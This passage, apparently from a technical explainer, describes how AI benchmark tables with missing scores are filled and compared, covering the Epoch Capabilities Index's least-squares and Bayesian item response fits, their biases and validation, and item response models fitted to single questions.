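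Evaluators also have more urgent uses for their money and time, so they are unlikely to test old models first. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused tests of new models while it works on the reliability of its existing results. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are squeezing safety testers, and that some get far less time with new models before release.

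### What rerunning cannot repair

Evaluators can't run a closed model after its developer withdraws it, whatever their budget. Even when a model is available, a rerun may not be the same test. Batzner and colleagues ran three small downloadable models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores for each question with HELM's official records. They could match the questions for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs from a longer list by a fixed random rule. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of that list, so the same rule selected entirely different pairs.

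On a reasoning test, one model officially scored zero because its answers began with a line break, which the program treated as the end of the answer. It scored some points in the rerun. Chance explains other differences between runs. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in each run, two runs will agree on that question with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 4%, this is 92%, about the agreement the group found on WikiFact, a factual knowledge test for which the models' answers were randomly sampled.

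Leaked test questions cause a different problem, mostly for newer models on older benchmarks. The weights of an old downloadable model are fixed, so they can't contain questions written later. A new model may have seen a popular old benchmark many times during training. Suppose it could solve 70% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the full set. It then scores 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. With a slope of 1, this raises its estimated capability by 0.3 units, or about half a year's progress. Epoch AI warns that such overlap may affect MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because developers have trained many models on similar material.

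Publishing detailed results can make test questions and answers more likely to leak. HELM released all its prompts and answers so others could check them, and the optional files in Every Eval Ever include questions with their correct answers. Epoch AI publishes many of its logs but blocks automated programs from reading them, to keep the questions out of training data. An old model tested today with a web browser could also find answers posted since its release.

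Tools complicate the comparison further. GPT-2 and the other early models that METR never reran are the extreme case, but even models that work with a modern scaffold may not suit it. CORE-Bench Hard has results for two versions of Claude Opus with both Claude Code and CORE-Agent, another scaffold:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
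| Claude Code | 42% | 78% | +36 points |

The drop for Opus 4.1 under Claude Code is four papers out of 45 and could be chance. The rise for Opus 4.5 is 16 papers, which is much less likely to be chance. Depending on the scaffold, the newer model is either slightly worse or far better than its predecessor. Taking each model's better result gives a gain of 27 points, which is probably the fairest comparison of what people could get out of each model. To apply that standard to ten older models, evaluators would have to try several scaffolds on each, and every extra scaffold would require another full set of runs.

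## The Epoch Capabilities Index, an item response model over whole benchmarks

Epoch AI leaves most of its table empty and fits an item response curve for each benchmark to the scores that exist, whereas HELM ran the missing tests. The resulting capability scores are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues developed the method in a 2025 paper with funding from Google DeepMind, where two of the five authors worked. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index itself is an independent product, which matters because it ranks Google's models against those of other companies.

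The worked example with benchmarks A and B compared two models through one linking model, but in a real table the connection can take several steps. Suppose a 2023 model was tested only on school-level mathematics and a 2026 model only on research-level mathematics. Some 2024 models were tested at both school and university level, and some 2025 models at both university and research level. The 2024 models' scores show how much harder the university test is than the school tests, and the 2025 models' scores show how much harder the research test is than the university test. Adding the two differences gives the difficulty gap between the school and research tests, so the 2023 and 2026 models can be compared.

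Errors accumulate along the chain. If each step is uncertain by 0.2 units of capability, two steps together are uncertain by about 0.28. Averaging four independent two-step chains would cut that to 0.14. The fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once instead of following each chain separately, so every overlap contributes information.

### The 2025 fit

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, a fill rate of about 19%. They needed a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in total. They fixed two of these in advance, using WinoGrande's difficulty to set the zero point and its slope to set the unit. The unit is otherwise arbitrary because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates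 very little. They had about five scores for each of the remaining 253 unknowns, compared with one in the worked example.

The fit uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded scores. An error of ten points counts four times as much as an error of five, regardless of the benchmark or the position on the curve.

A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents the older formula, which divides a strength of 0.1 by the number of free unknowns and multiplies the result by the sum of all the squared values. With 253 unknowns, each squared value has a weight of about 0.0004. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in the 2025 paper, so its penalty would be about the same as the penalty for missing a single score by five points, which hardly matters for a model with a dozen varied scores.

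The penalty matters a lot for a model with four scores of 100%. The curve never quite reaches 100%, so least squares alone would raise the model's capability without limit. If all four benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the penalty stops the estimate at about 3.9. A much stronger model with the same four scores would also get 3.9, because the scores show only that capability is high and the penalty determines the number.

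Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, as well as systems tuned to a single benchmark, such as agents built for SWE-bench Verified, which rarely have scores on anything else. When a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, they kept the highest. This slightly favours models that are tested often. If three settings are equally good and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the three is about 2.5 points too high on average. Near the middle of a curve with a slope of 1, that adds 0.1 units of capability, or about two months of progress at the paper's average rate.

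The error bars in the paper show how far one estimate has to move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. They indicate which estimates the data constrain poorly, but they aren't probabilities, so they don't measure how likely it is that one model is really better than another.

### The Bayesian fit

The index now fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes in its version of 1 December 2026. The fit starts from a prior, which sets out which values are plausible before the scores are taken into account. It then draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring those that make the recorded scores likely. A model's published score is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

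The fit also needs an assumption about how far real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and first moves any score of 0% or 100% to 0.1% or 99.9%. Every benchmark has its own amount of scatter, and the scatter shrinks towards the ends of the curve:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here s is the benchmark's scatter at an expected score of 50%. With s at 10 points, the formula gives 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve shows roughly how precisely one score locates a model. This is the result for a slope of 1, next to the same sum with a scatter of 10 points everywhere, which is how least squares treats the scores:

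| Expected score | Curve rises per unit of capability | Uncertainty, shrinking scatter | Uncertainty, constant scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 0.4 units | 0.4 units |
| 90% | 9 points | 0.7 units | 1.1 units |
| 99% | 1 point | 2 units | 10 units |

A score of 99% therefore still carries some weight in the Bayesian fit, while in least squares it carries almost none. This helps when a strong model has few scores, as long as the last few points reflect ability, which they may not. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the fit will treat the missing points as evidence that the model is only 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

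The Bayesian fit also estimates a separate scatter for each benchmark, so it gives more weight to scores on benchmarks with less scatter. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 1 and its score on another implies 2. Least squares would put the model near 1.5. If the first benchmark has a scatter of 5 points and the second a scatter of 15, the Bayesian fit gives the first nine times the weight and puts the model near 1.1. This weighting can decide the rank of a model with only four scores.

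The prior for capability is flat from −50 to 50, a range far wider than any plausible estimate. Unlike the old penalty, it doesn't pull a thinly tested model towards zero. Epoch assumes that slopes cluster around a typical value and estimates from the data how tightly. If the spread is at the middle value of its prior, about two-thirds of slopes lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one. The slope of a benchmark with 60 scores depends mostly on those scores, while the slope of a benchmark with five stays near the typical value. Epoch treats scatter the same way, so a benchmark whose five scores happen to lie exactly on a curve doesn't dominate the index.

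Epoch now makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, instead of anchoring the scale to a single benchmark. It then rescales and shifts each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the 2025 scale, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had capabilities of 1.81 and 1.97, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 to 29 index points.

The index values of the two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes them by definition. Uncertainty about the gap between the anchors on the scale used for fitting instead affects the values of other models. For example, a model 0.6 units above GPT-5 on that scale has an index value of 166 in a draw where the gap is 0.75 units, and 164 in a draw where it is 0.85 units. The effect is largest for models far from both anchors, which are the newest and the oldest.

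Slopes look small on the new scale, but they mean the same thing as before. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

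Epoch AI measured the frontier improving by 14 points a year after September 2024. At that rate, frontier scores would take about two and a half years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and less than one year on ARC-AGI. WeirdML can therefore link models released years apart. ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength more sharply, but a model from two years earlier will score near the bottom of the benchmark's range.

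Epoch reports that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the fit, so the standard sampling procedure needs about 12,000 draws per run before its results settle. A short trial run that measures these correlations first reduces the main run to 1,000 draws. The correlations reflect the same problem as in the worked example, where the scores would be the same if the benchmark were harder and the models stronger than assumed.

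### Which models the entry rule excludes

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all of its scores, including those near 0% or 100%. The older rule required four benchmarks, whatever the scores. Epoch AI's FAQ still gives the older rule and says the minimum keeps scores "stable and fair". The stricter rule also excludes models with only perfect scores, whose estimates could drift far up the scale with a flat prior.

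The rule excludes weak models that score near zero on all current tests, and strong models tested mostly on old, easy benchmarks. It can be too strict for the second group. Suppose one model scores 96%, 94%, 93%, 92%, 70%, 55% and 40%, and another scores 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. By the arithmetic of the scatter table, the first model's seven scores locate it about as well as the second model's four. Only the second model gets an index value, because the first has just three scores in the required range.

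Chance also affects whether some models near the limits are included. A strong model with three middling scores and an expected score of 91% on its fourth benchmark is included if it scores 89% and excluded if it scores 92%. The index is therefore more likely to include borderline strong models that scored slightly below expectation and borderline weak models that scored slightly above it. The effect on any one model is small, but it slightly narrows the range of the index at both ends.

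Specialised models and models with restricted access are missing from the ECI more often, because fewer people run general tests on them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview appears in Epoch's separate cybersecurity index but has no general ECI value. A specialised model that is included may receive a low value even if it is excellent in its own field.

### The switch in November 2026

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads the index, announced its Bayesian version in a report of 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*. The new version's stated advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly.

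Values published in September 2026 come from the older method. GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. For some earlier models the Epoch AI trend data also give 90% intervals:

| Model | Index value, September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
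| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The switch could not change the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, because both methods fix them at 130 and 150. Other models' values could change, but a difference between September and December might not come from the method. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds scores, which can shift a model's value even if its own data haven't changed. Isolating the effect of the method would require fitting the September table with both methods.

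Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is consistently ahead, because part of each interval comes from uncertainty about the benchmarks, which shifts both models' scores together. The overlap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the table therefore doesn't show that they are tied. Suppose three draws put one model at 145, 148 and 151 and another at 143, 146 and 149. Their ranges overlap, but the first model is two points ahead in every draw. A Bayesian fit keeps the draws, so Epoch can compare two models directly by counting how often one beats the other.

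Epoch still uses least squares for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. For each index, it holds the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that subject alone. To get an interval, it draws about 1,000 sets of benchmark values from the general fit. For each set, it resamples the model's scores ten times with replacement and refits each time, for a total of about 10,000 refits.

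Resampling works badly for a model with very few scores, and a model needs only two benchmarks to enter a subject index. If a model's two mathematics scores correspond to index values of 150 and 152, every resample gives a value between them. The interval will then be narrow, apart from the width added by the benchmark draws, even though the two scores may agree by chance. The Bayesian fit avoids this by estimating how much scores on each benchmark scatter across all models and applying that scatter to models with only two scores.

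The subject indices also can't show whether mathematics has advanced faster than software engineering, because their benchmark values come from the general fit, which makes every subject rise at the same overall pace. They can only show that a model, or a family of models, does better in one subject than its general value suggests.

### Benchmarks that look too hard

Missing scores do the most harm when the observed scores provide little information, as on new and difficult benchmarks. The model probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. In Ho and colleagues' data, most Cybench scores were clustered at the bottom.

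At the floor, the scores can't separate difficulty from slope. Here are two possible descriptions of one new benchmark:

| Model's capability | Score if difficulty is 3.8 and slope is 3 | Score if difficulty is 6.2 and slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 2.3 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2.6 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3.2 | 14% | 5% |

If only the three weaker models have scores, the descriptions differ by about a point at most. The fit by Ho and colleagues typically misses scores by far more than that, so it can't distinguish between them. The Bayesian fit will favor whichever slope is closer to that of the other benchmarks. If that is the shallow slope but the benchmark is actually steep, the estimated difficulty will be 2.4 units too high, which is more than four years of progress at the 2025 paper's rate.

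The next strong model would then get too much credit. Suppose its true capability is 3.2 and it scores 14%. With the benchmark's difficulty estimated at 6.2 and its slope at 1, that score alone would imply a capability of 4.4. The model's other scores lower this estimate, and refitting with the new score gives the benchmark a steeper curve. But the correction depends on the model's other results, and a new model often has few of them.

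A shallow benchmark could in principle cause the opposite error. Overestimates of difficulty are still to be expected, because scores of zero rule out easy benchmarks but not extremely hard ones. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 takes a benchmark of 50 tasks with a slope of 1. It would fail every task about 9% of the time if the benchmark's difficulty were 5, about 40% if it were 6, and about 88% if it were 8. Since the zeros become more probable as difficulty rises, they set no upper limit on it, and an average over Bayesian draws will include some very high values.

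### Models with few scores

A model's capability estimate can also be wrong if the model has too few results. When Ho and colleagues refitted their data with a looser overlap rule, the estimates were similar overall, but more models seemed much stronger or weaker than expected.

Capability estimates are less precise when they average fewer scores. For a model with a true capability of 2, tested on benchmarks with a difficulty of 2, a slope of 1 and a scatter of 10 points in each score, one score locates the capability to within about 0.4 units, four to within 0.2 and sixteen to within 0.1. A single bad score also distorts the estimate more when there are fewer scores. If a leak raises one result from 50% to 70%, that result alone gives an estimate 0.85 units too high. With three scores, the average rises by about 0.28 units, or half a year of progress. With twelve, it rises by 0.07.

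This problem also affects the oldest models in the index. Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023, but they also made a fit that included around 100 earlier results. That fit gave capability estimates of 1.01 for a version of GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people felt that the earlier step was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later change felt gradual because more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable. The table doesn't show which explanation matters more.

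### How well the fit reproduces known scores

Ho and colleagues measured how well the fitted model's predictions matched the recorded scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The method should do best on these benchmarks. Thinly covered benchmarks, such as CommonSenseQA 2.0, have too few scores to judge the fit.

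A fit should be able to match scores that it has already used. The harder test is ten-fold cross-validation, in which one hides a tenth of the scores, fits the rest, predicts the hidden ones and repeats this until every score has had its turn. Ho and colleagues did this for the S-shaped curve and for a simpler rule, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%:

| | R² | Mean squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
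| S-shaped curve | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Clipped straight line | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

A mean squared error of 0.0098 corresponds to a typical error of about ten points. Ho and colleagues don't say whether they measured it on hidden scores, but their AIC, which combines the fit to visible scores with a penalty for each parameter, suggests that they did. If they used the usual least-squares formula, the AIC implies a typical error of only about seven points on the visible scores.

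This method's held-out error is about ten points, which probably understates the error on the cells people want to fill. Cross-validation hides known scores at random, and these mostly pair models and benchmarks of similar age. The cells people want to fill are further from the known scores, like the score of a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark. Schram and colleagues found that errors were several times larger when whole languages were missing than when the gaps were random.

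The S-shaped curve and the straight line fit the known scores almost equally well, but they can predict different scores for models far below a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, and the line matches the curve around 50%. For a model with a capability of 3, both give 50%, and at 4 the curve gives 73% and the line 75%. At 0, the curve gives 5% and the line gives 0%. The known scores include too few from models that far below a benchmark to show which is right.

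Comparing the index with an outside measure avoids some of these problems. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts METR's time horizons from capability, using a random 60% of the models for which METR had a horizon, and tested it on the rest. The formula, horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58) in minutes, reached an R² of 0.85. It gives about 4 minutes for the first GPT-4, 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three hours for GPT-5, compared with 3.5, 60 and 214 minutes on METR's newer task suite.

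The index did better at this than most single benchmarks. The median was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks that shared at least five models with METR's list, and the other 20 shared too few to compare. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

This match is good evidence that the index isn't an artifact of the fit, since METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the index can rank models from the same year, because the general rise in capabilities over time inflates the match, as it does the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks, compared with 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but some agreement is guaranteed because the index is computed from those benchmarks.

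### One scale or several

The method assumes that one number can describe an AI model. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham tested this with a principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all of them. The second component was the Claude pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. It was only slightly larger than what random data of the same shape would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work and computer use. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

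This analysis needs a full table, so Burnham had to fill the gaps before looking for components. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, then filled each empty cell with the average score of the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight. A filled score therefore reflects how similar models did. If a Claude model is unusually good at a test it never took, and its nearest neighbours are ordinary models of similar strength, its filled score will be ordinary too, which hides the specialisation. If its neighbours are other Claude models, the filled scores can make the family pattern look stronger than it does in the measured scores. The second component's size and borderline significance are hard to trust because the filling could have inflated or reduced both.

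Burnham also gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. A single underlying ability may govern performance on all tasks, so any improvement raises every score. Or the abilities may be unrelated, and developers improve all of them at once because customers want all of them. The benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both cases. He takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for unrelated abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

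The difference matters for imputation. A mathematics score is a sound basis for estimating a missing coding score if one ability underlies both. If the scores are correlated because developers have improved separate abilities together, the estimate is reliable only for models whose developers continue to do so.

More recent subject indices show enough specialisation to reverse a ranking. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167. Epoch found in May that most generations of Claude models had scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. The gap between Claude models' mathematics and general scores may be closing, since the two were within one point of each other for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

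The single scale fits human test-takers much worse. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, while many AI models show the reverse. For example, a person might score 95% on a puzzle test with a difficulty of 3 and 30% on a science test with a difficulty of 1, both with a slope of 1. The puzzle score implies an ability of 5.9, and the science score implies 0.2. A compromise of 3 would predict 50% on the puzzles and 88% on the science test, both far from the actual scores.

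In 2026 a group outside Epoch rebuilt the index with four skill scales and nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for every skill, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The group named the scales after the benchmarks that define them: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The four-scale model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-scale model.

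But the table was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and each test-taker now had four abilities to estimate. Repeated runs of the same fit produced different scales. They agreed only after the group assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human levels differently, which moved some forecasts of when AI would overtake those levels by years. Since mid-2024, no frontier model had taken the tests that best define the fourth scale, so the group left that scale out of its forecasts. The single scale therefore has a known error, but correcting it would take more scores than anyone has.

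Ho and colleagues suggest versions with several dimensions as future work. They also concede that the fit depends on how people package questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the same questions and answers count nearly twice. For example, a model whose coding score points to a capability of 1.5 and whose mathematics score points to 2.5 averages 2, but if the mathematics test is split in half, the average is 2.17. The Bayesian version estimates a scatter for each benchmark, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it still treats the two halves as independent evidence. Splitting can even get a model into the index, since a middling result on one benchmark becomes four middling results if the benchmark's publisher reports four parts separately.

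### Whether the fit may ignore the empty cells

Both versions of the index use only the available scores. Ignoring the missing scores is mostly safe when testers choose models by general strength, because a model's other scores usually show how strong it is. Epoch chooses this way when it concentrates on models that could be at the frontier.

The index is biased when testers choose benchmarks that match a strength the single scale leaves out. Suppose a model has a general capability of 2 but is half a unit better at coding and half a unit worse with images. The fit puts it at about 2.3 if people run it on four coding tests and one visual test, and at 2.5 if they run it only on coding tests. The reported scores are accurate, but the missing visual scores would have been lower than the fit predicts, so for a one-number index they are missing not at random. With several skill scales, the same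 gaps could be harmless if other scores in the table revealed the weakness with images.

Unpublished low scores push in another direction because they also make the benchmark look easier. Suppose several weak models should each score 3% on a new test, but only the lucky ones, which score about 6%, have their results published. With a slope of 1, the benchmark will then look 0.7 units easier than it is. This counteracts the overestimate that floor scores cause, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

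Epoch responds to concerns about selective reporting by saying that it and independent leaderboards publish their scores regardless of outcome. This addresses hidden scores better than selective testing, because leaderboards also choose which models to include. Ho and colleagues' test for selective reporting doesn't settle the question, because it could miss omissions by individual developers.

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a speed-up by simulating models and benchmarks with known capabilities and difficulties. They gave each model a random 25% of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. A model's strengths therefore didn't affect which benchmarks it took, so the simulations don't show how far the index can drift when strengths do affect that choice. A simulation in which coding specialists mostly took coding tests would show this,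 and it would need no new evaluations, only a different rule for choosing which scores are missing.

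## Item response models fitted to single questions

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from whole-benchmark scores, which don't show which questions a model answered correctly. A model that answers six questions out of ten correctly scores 60%, but 210 different sets of six questions give that score. Item response models, which educational testers developed, are fitted to the individual answers. The data form a table with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, and is empty if the answer is missing.

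Fitting item response models to single questions lets researchers identify which questions separate strong AI models from weak ones. They can then estimate an AI model's score on a long benchmark from a few well-chosen questions, which would make older models much cheaper to test. But they first need reliable parameter estimates for thousands of questions, and usually only a few dozen or a few hundred AI models have answered them.

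### From answers to a capability

The two-parameter model uses the same curve as the index, but each question has its own difficulty and slope. The curve gives the probability of a correct answer instead of an expected score.

Suppose three questions have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. A model gets the two easier ones right and the hardest one wrong. For any assumed capability, the curve gives the chance of each result, and multiplying the three chances gives the chance of the whole pattern:

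| Assumed capability | Chance of this pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 11% |

The estimated capability is about 1.8, the value at which this pattern of answers is most probable. With only three answers, the estimate is uncertain by about 1.3 units either way. Three right answers would give no best estimate because, as with perfect benchmark scores, a higher capability would always make them more probable. Researchers therefore usually add a prior that makes extreme capabilities unlikely.

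A model's estimated capability depends on which questions it answers correctly as well as how many, unless all the slopes are equal, in which case only the number matters. For example, if two questions both have a difficulty of 1, but the first has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0.5, a model that answers only the first correctly has an estimated capability of 1.9, while a model that answers only the second correctly has an estimated capability of 0.1.

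*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, warns that such results are easy to misinterpret because "capability" no longer means accuracy. In a real example from a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 answered 245 of 337 questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 247, but their fitted capabilities were almost one standard deviation apart. Whether that gap is real depends on how accurate the estimated slopes are.

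Fitting single questions helps fill gaps mainly because it can estimate how a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a new test has equal numbers of questions with difficulties of 1, 3 and 5, all with a slope of 1. An old model with a capability of 1 should get 50%, 12% and 2% of them right, or 21% overall. An index that treats the whole test as one benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1 would predict 12%. It can correct for this only by estimating a shallower slope from other models' scores.

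### Choosing the questions

A question reveals most about a model when the model has an even chance of answering it. The standard measure is called information:

information = slope² × chance of a right answer × chance of a wrong answer

The information from different questions adds up, and the uncertainty of the capability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a slope of 1, this is how many questions it takes to bring the uncertainty down to half a unit:

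| Question's difficulty above the model's capability | Chance of a right answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 27% | 20 |
| 2 | 12% | 38 |
| 3 | 5% | 89 |
| 4 | 2% | 226 |

Doubling the slope cuts the number of well-matched questions needed from 16 to 4. In adaptive testing, a program asks one question, updates the capability estimate and then picks the most informative question for the new estimate. A weak old model soon gets easier questions. These can come from an older benchmark if enough other models have answered both the old questions and the new ones. The evaluator then calculates the old model's chance of correctly answering each question on the new benchmark and averages the results.

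Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested adaptive selection on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated the question values from three-quarters of their models and predicted the full scores of the rest, using 20 random splits. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave errors 18–34% lower than ten random ones. These benchmarks have 296 to 1,318 questions, so asking about ten reduces the number of questions by 97–99%.

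With 25 questions, the advantage over random questions shrank to 4–21%, and with 50, they did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The average of a random sample gets closer to the full score as the sample grows, while a prediction from a fitted curve keeps whatever error the curve has. Short adaptive tests are therefore most useful when each question is expensive.

### Sixteen questions for 112 tasks

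Researchers can also predict a model's scores on tasks it hasn't been tested on. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, drawn from 27 datasets. Every model answered every question, which gave them a complete table of about 7 million answers.

Their model has several dimensions, or abilities, as does the four-scale version of Epoch's index. One general ability counts for every question, and the weights on the others vary by question.

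Krumdick and colleagues fitted the question values to 55 models and treated the other ten as new, repeating this for 20 random splits. The program could ask a new model questions from only 16 tasks and had to predict its scores on 112 others. It chose each question to most reduce the uncertainty of those predictions. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

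Some of that error comes from chance in the real scores, which Krumdick and colleagues measured on 128 questions per task. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone puts its score off by about 3.5 points on average. The errors also varied by task, and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, remained hard to predict even after 128 questions.

Some questions take far more computing than others. With GPT-4o, a question about faulty tables took 60 times as much as one about world religions. Choosing questions by their information per unit of expected computing cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions that took the least computing worked much worse because they were not informative enough.

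At $15 per million tokens, this saves less than $2 per model. The same proportional saving would matter much more for agent benchmarks. But Krumdick and colleagues used mostly short tasks with clear answers, and they warn that long tasks may need abilities their questions don't measure. They also left out reasoning models, apart from a small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where they found no significant loss of accuracy.

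This is close to what backfilling requires, because the new models had never taken the 112 tasks but other models had. However, the ten models were selected at random, whereas a 2023 model added to a table of 2026 models would be weaker than all the models used to estimate the question values. Its predicted scores would therefore depend on parts of the curves where no model had been tested.

### When models answered different questions

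An item response model also needs linking models, which must have answered the same questions. Helm and colleagues designed a method for tables without that overlap. It compares the text of models' answers to similar questions, so it can compare two models that share no questions.

The method turns every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares each answer from one model with each answer from another, giving more weight to pairs whose questions are alike. Suppose two such pairs have question weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their answers have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3. The similarity of the two models is then (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.78. The method uses these similarities to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, where models with similar answers lie close together. It predicts a model's score on a task by averaging the scores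 of the five nearest models that have taken that task.

Helm and colleagues tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. Each model answered its own random questions from every task. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | HELM, one question per task | HELM, eight questions | Every Eval Ever, one question | Every Eval Ever, eight questions |
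|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's own answers | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Item response model | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Map of similar models | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Map combined with the model's own average | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The item response model did badly on HELM because too few models had answered the same questions. If 93 models each answer eight of a task's 500 questions, each question gets about 1.5 answers on average, far too few to estimate its difficulty and slope.

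The map can also estimate a score when a model has answered no questions from a task. Helm and colleagues also combined it with matrix completion, the method behind BenchPress, which fills a table's empty cells by assuming that a few underlying factors explain the whole table. The combination had an error of 6.9 points on the Every Eval Ever tasks, compared with 9.6 for matrix completion alone. On HELM, the improvement was small and not statistically significant when all 93 models were available. With only ten models, the improvement was larger, with an error of 12.0 points compared with 13.9.

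These errors may be slightly higher than in everyday use, because Helm and colleagues excluded all models by the same developer when predicting a model's score. But they removed cells at random and concede that real gaps are not random. Models that answered completely different questions may also be rarer than the set-up suggests. In the Every Eval Ever data, models had answered almost identical questions on 26 of 33 tasks.

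### Too few models for so many questions

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues challenged this approach in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026). The standard tools for fitting item response models come from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a short exam. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook lists a table of 93 models and 4,751 questions for BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, and one of 14 test-takers and 812 tasks for the web-browsing benchmark WebArena.

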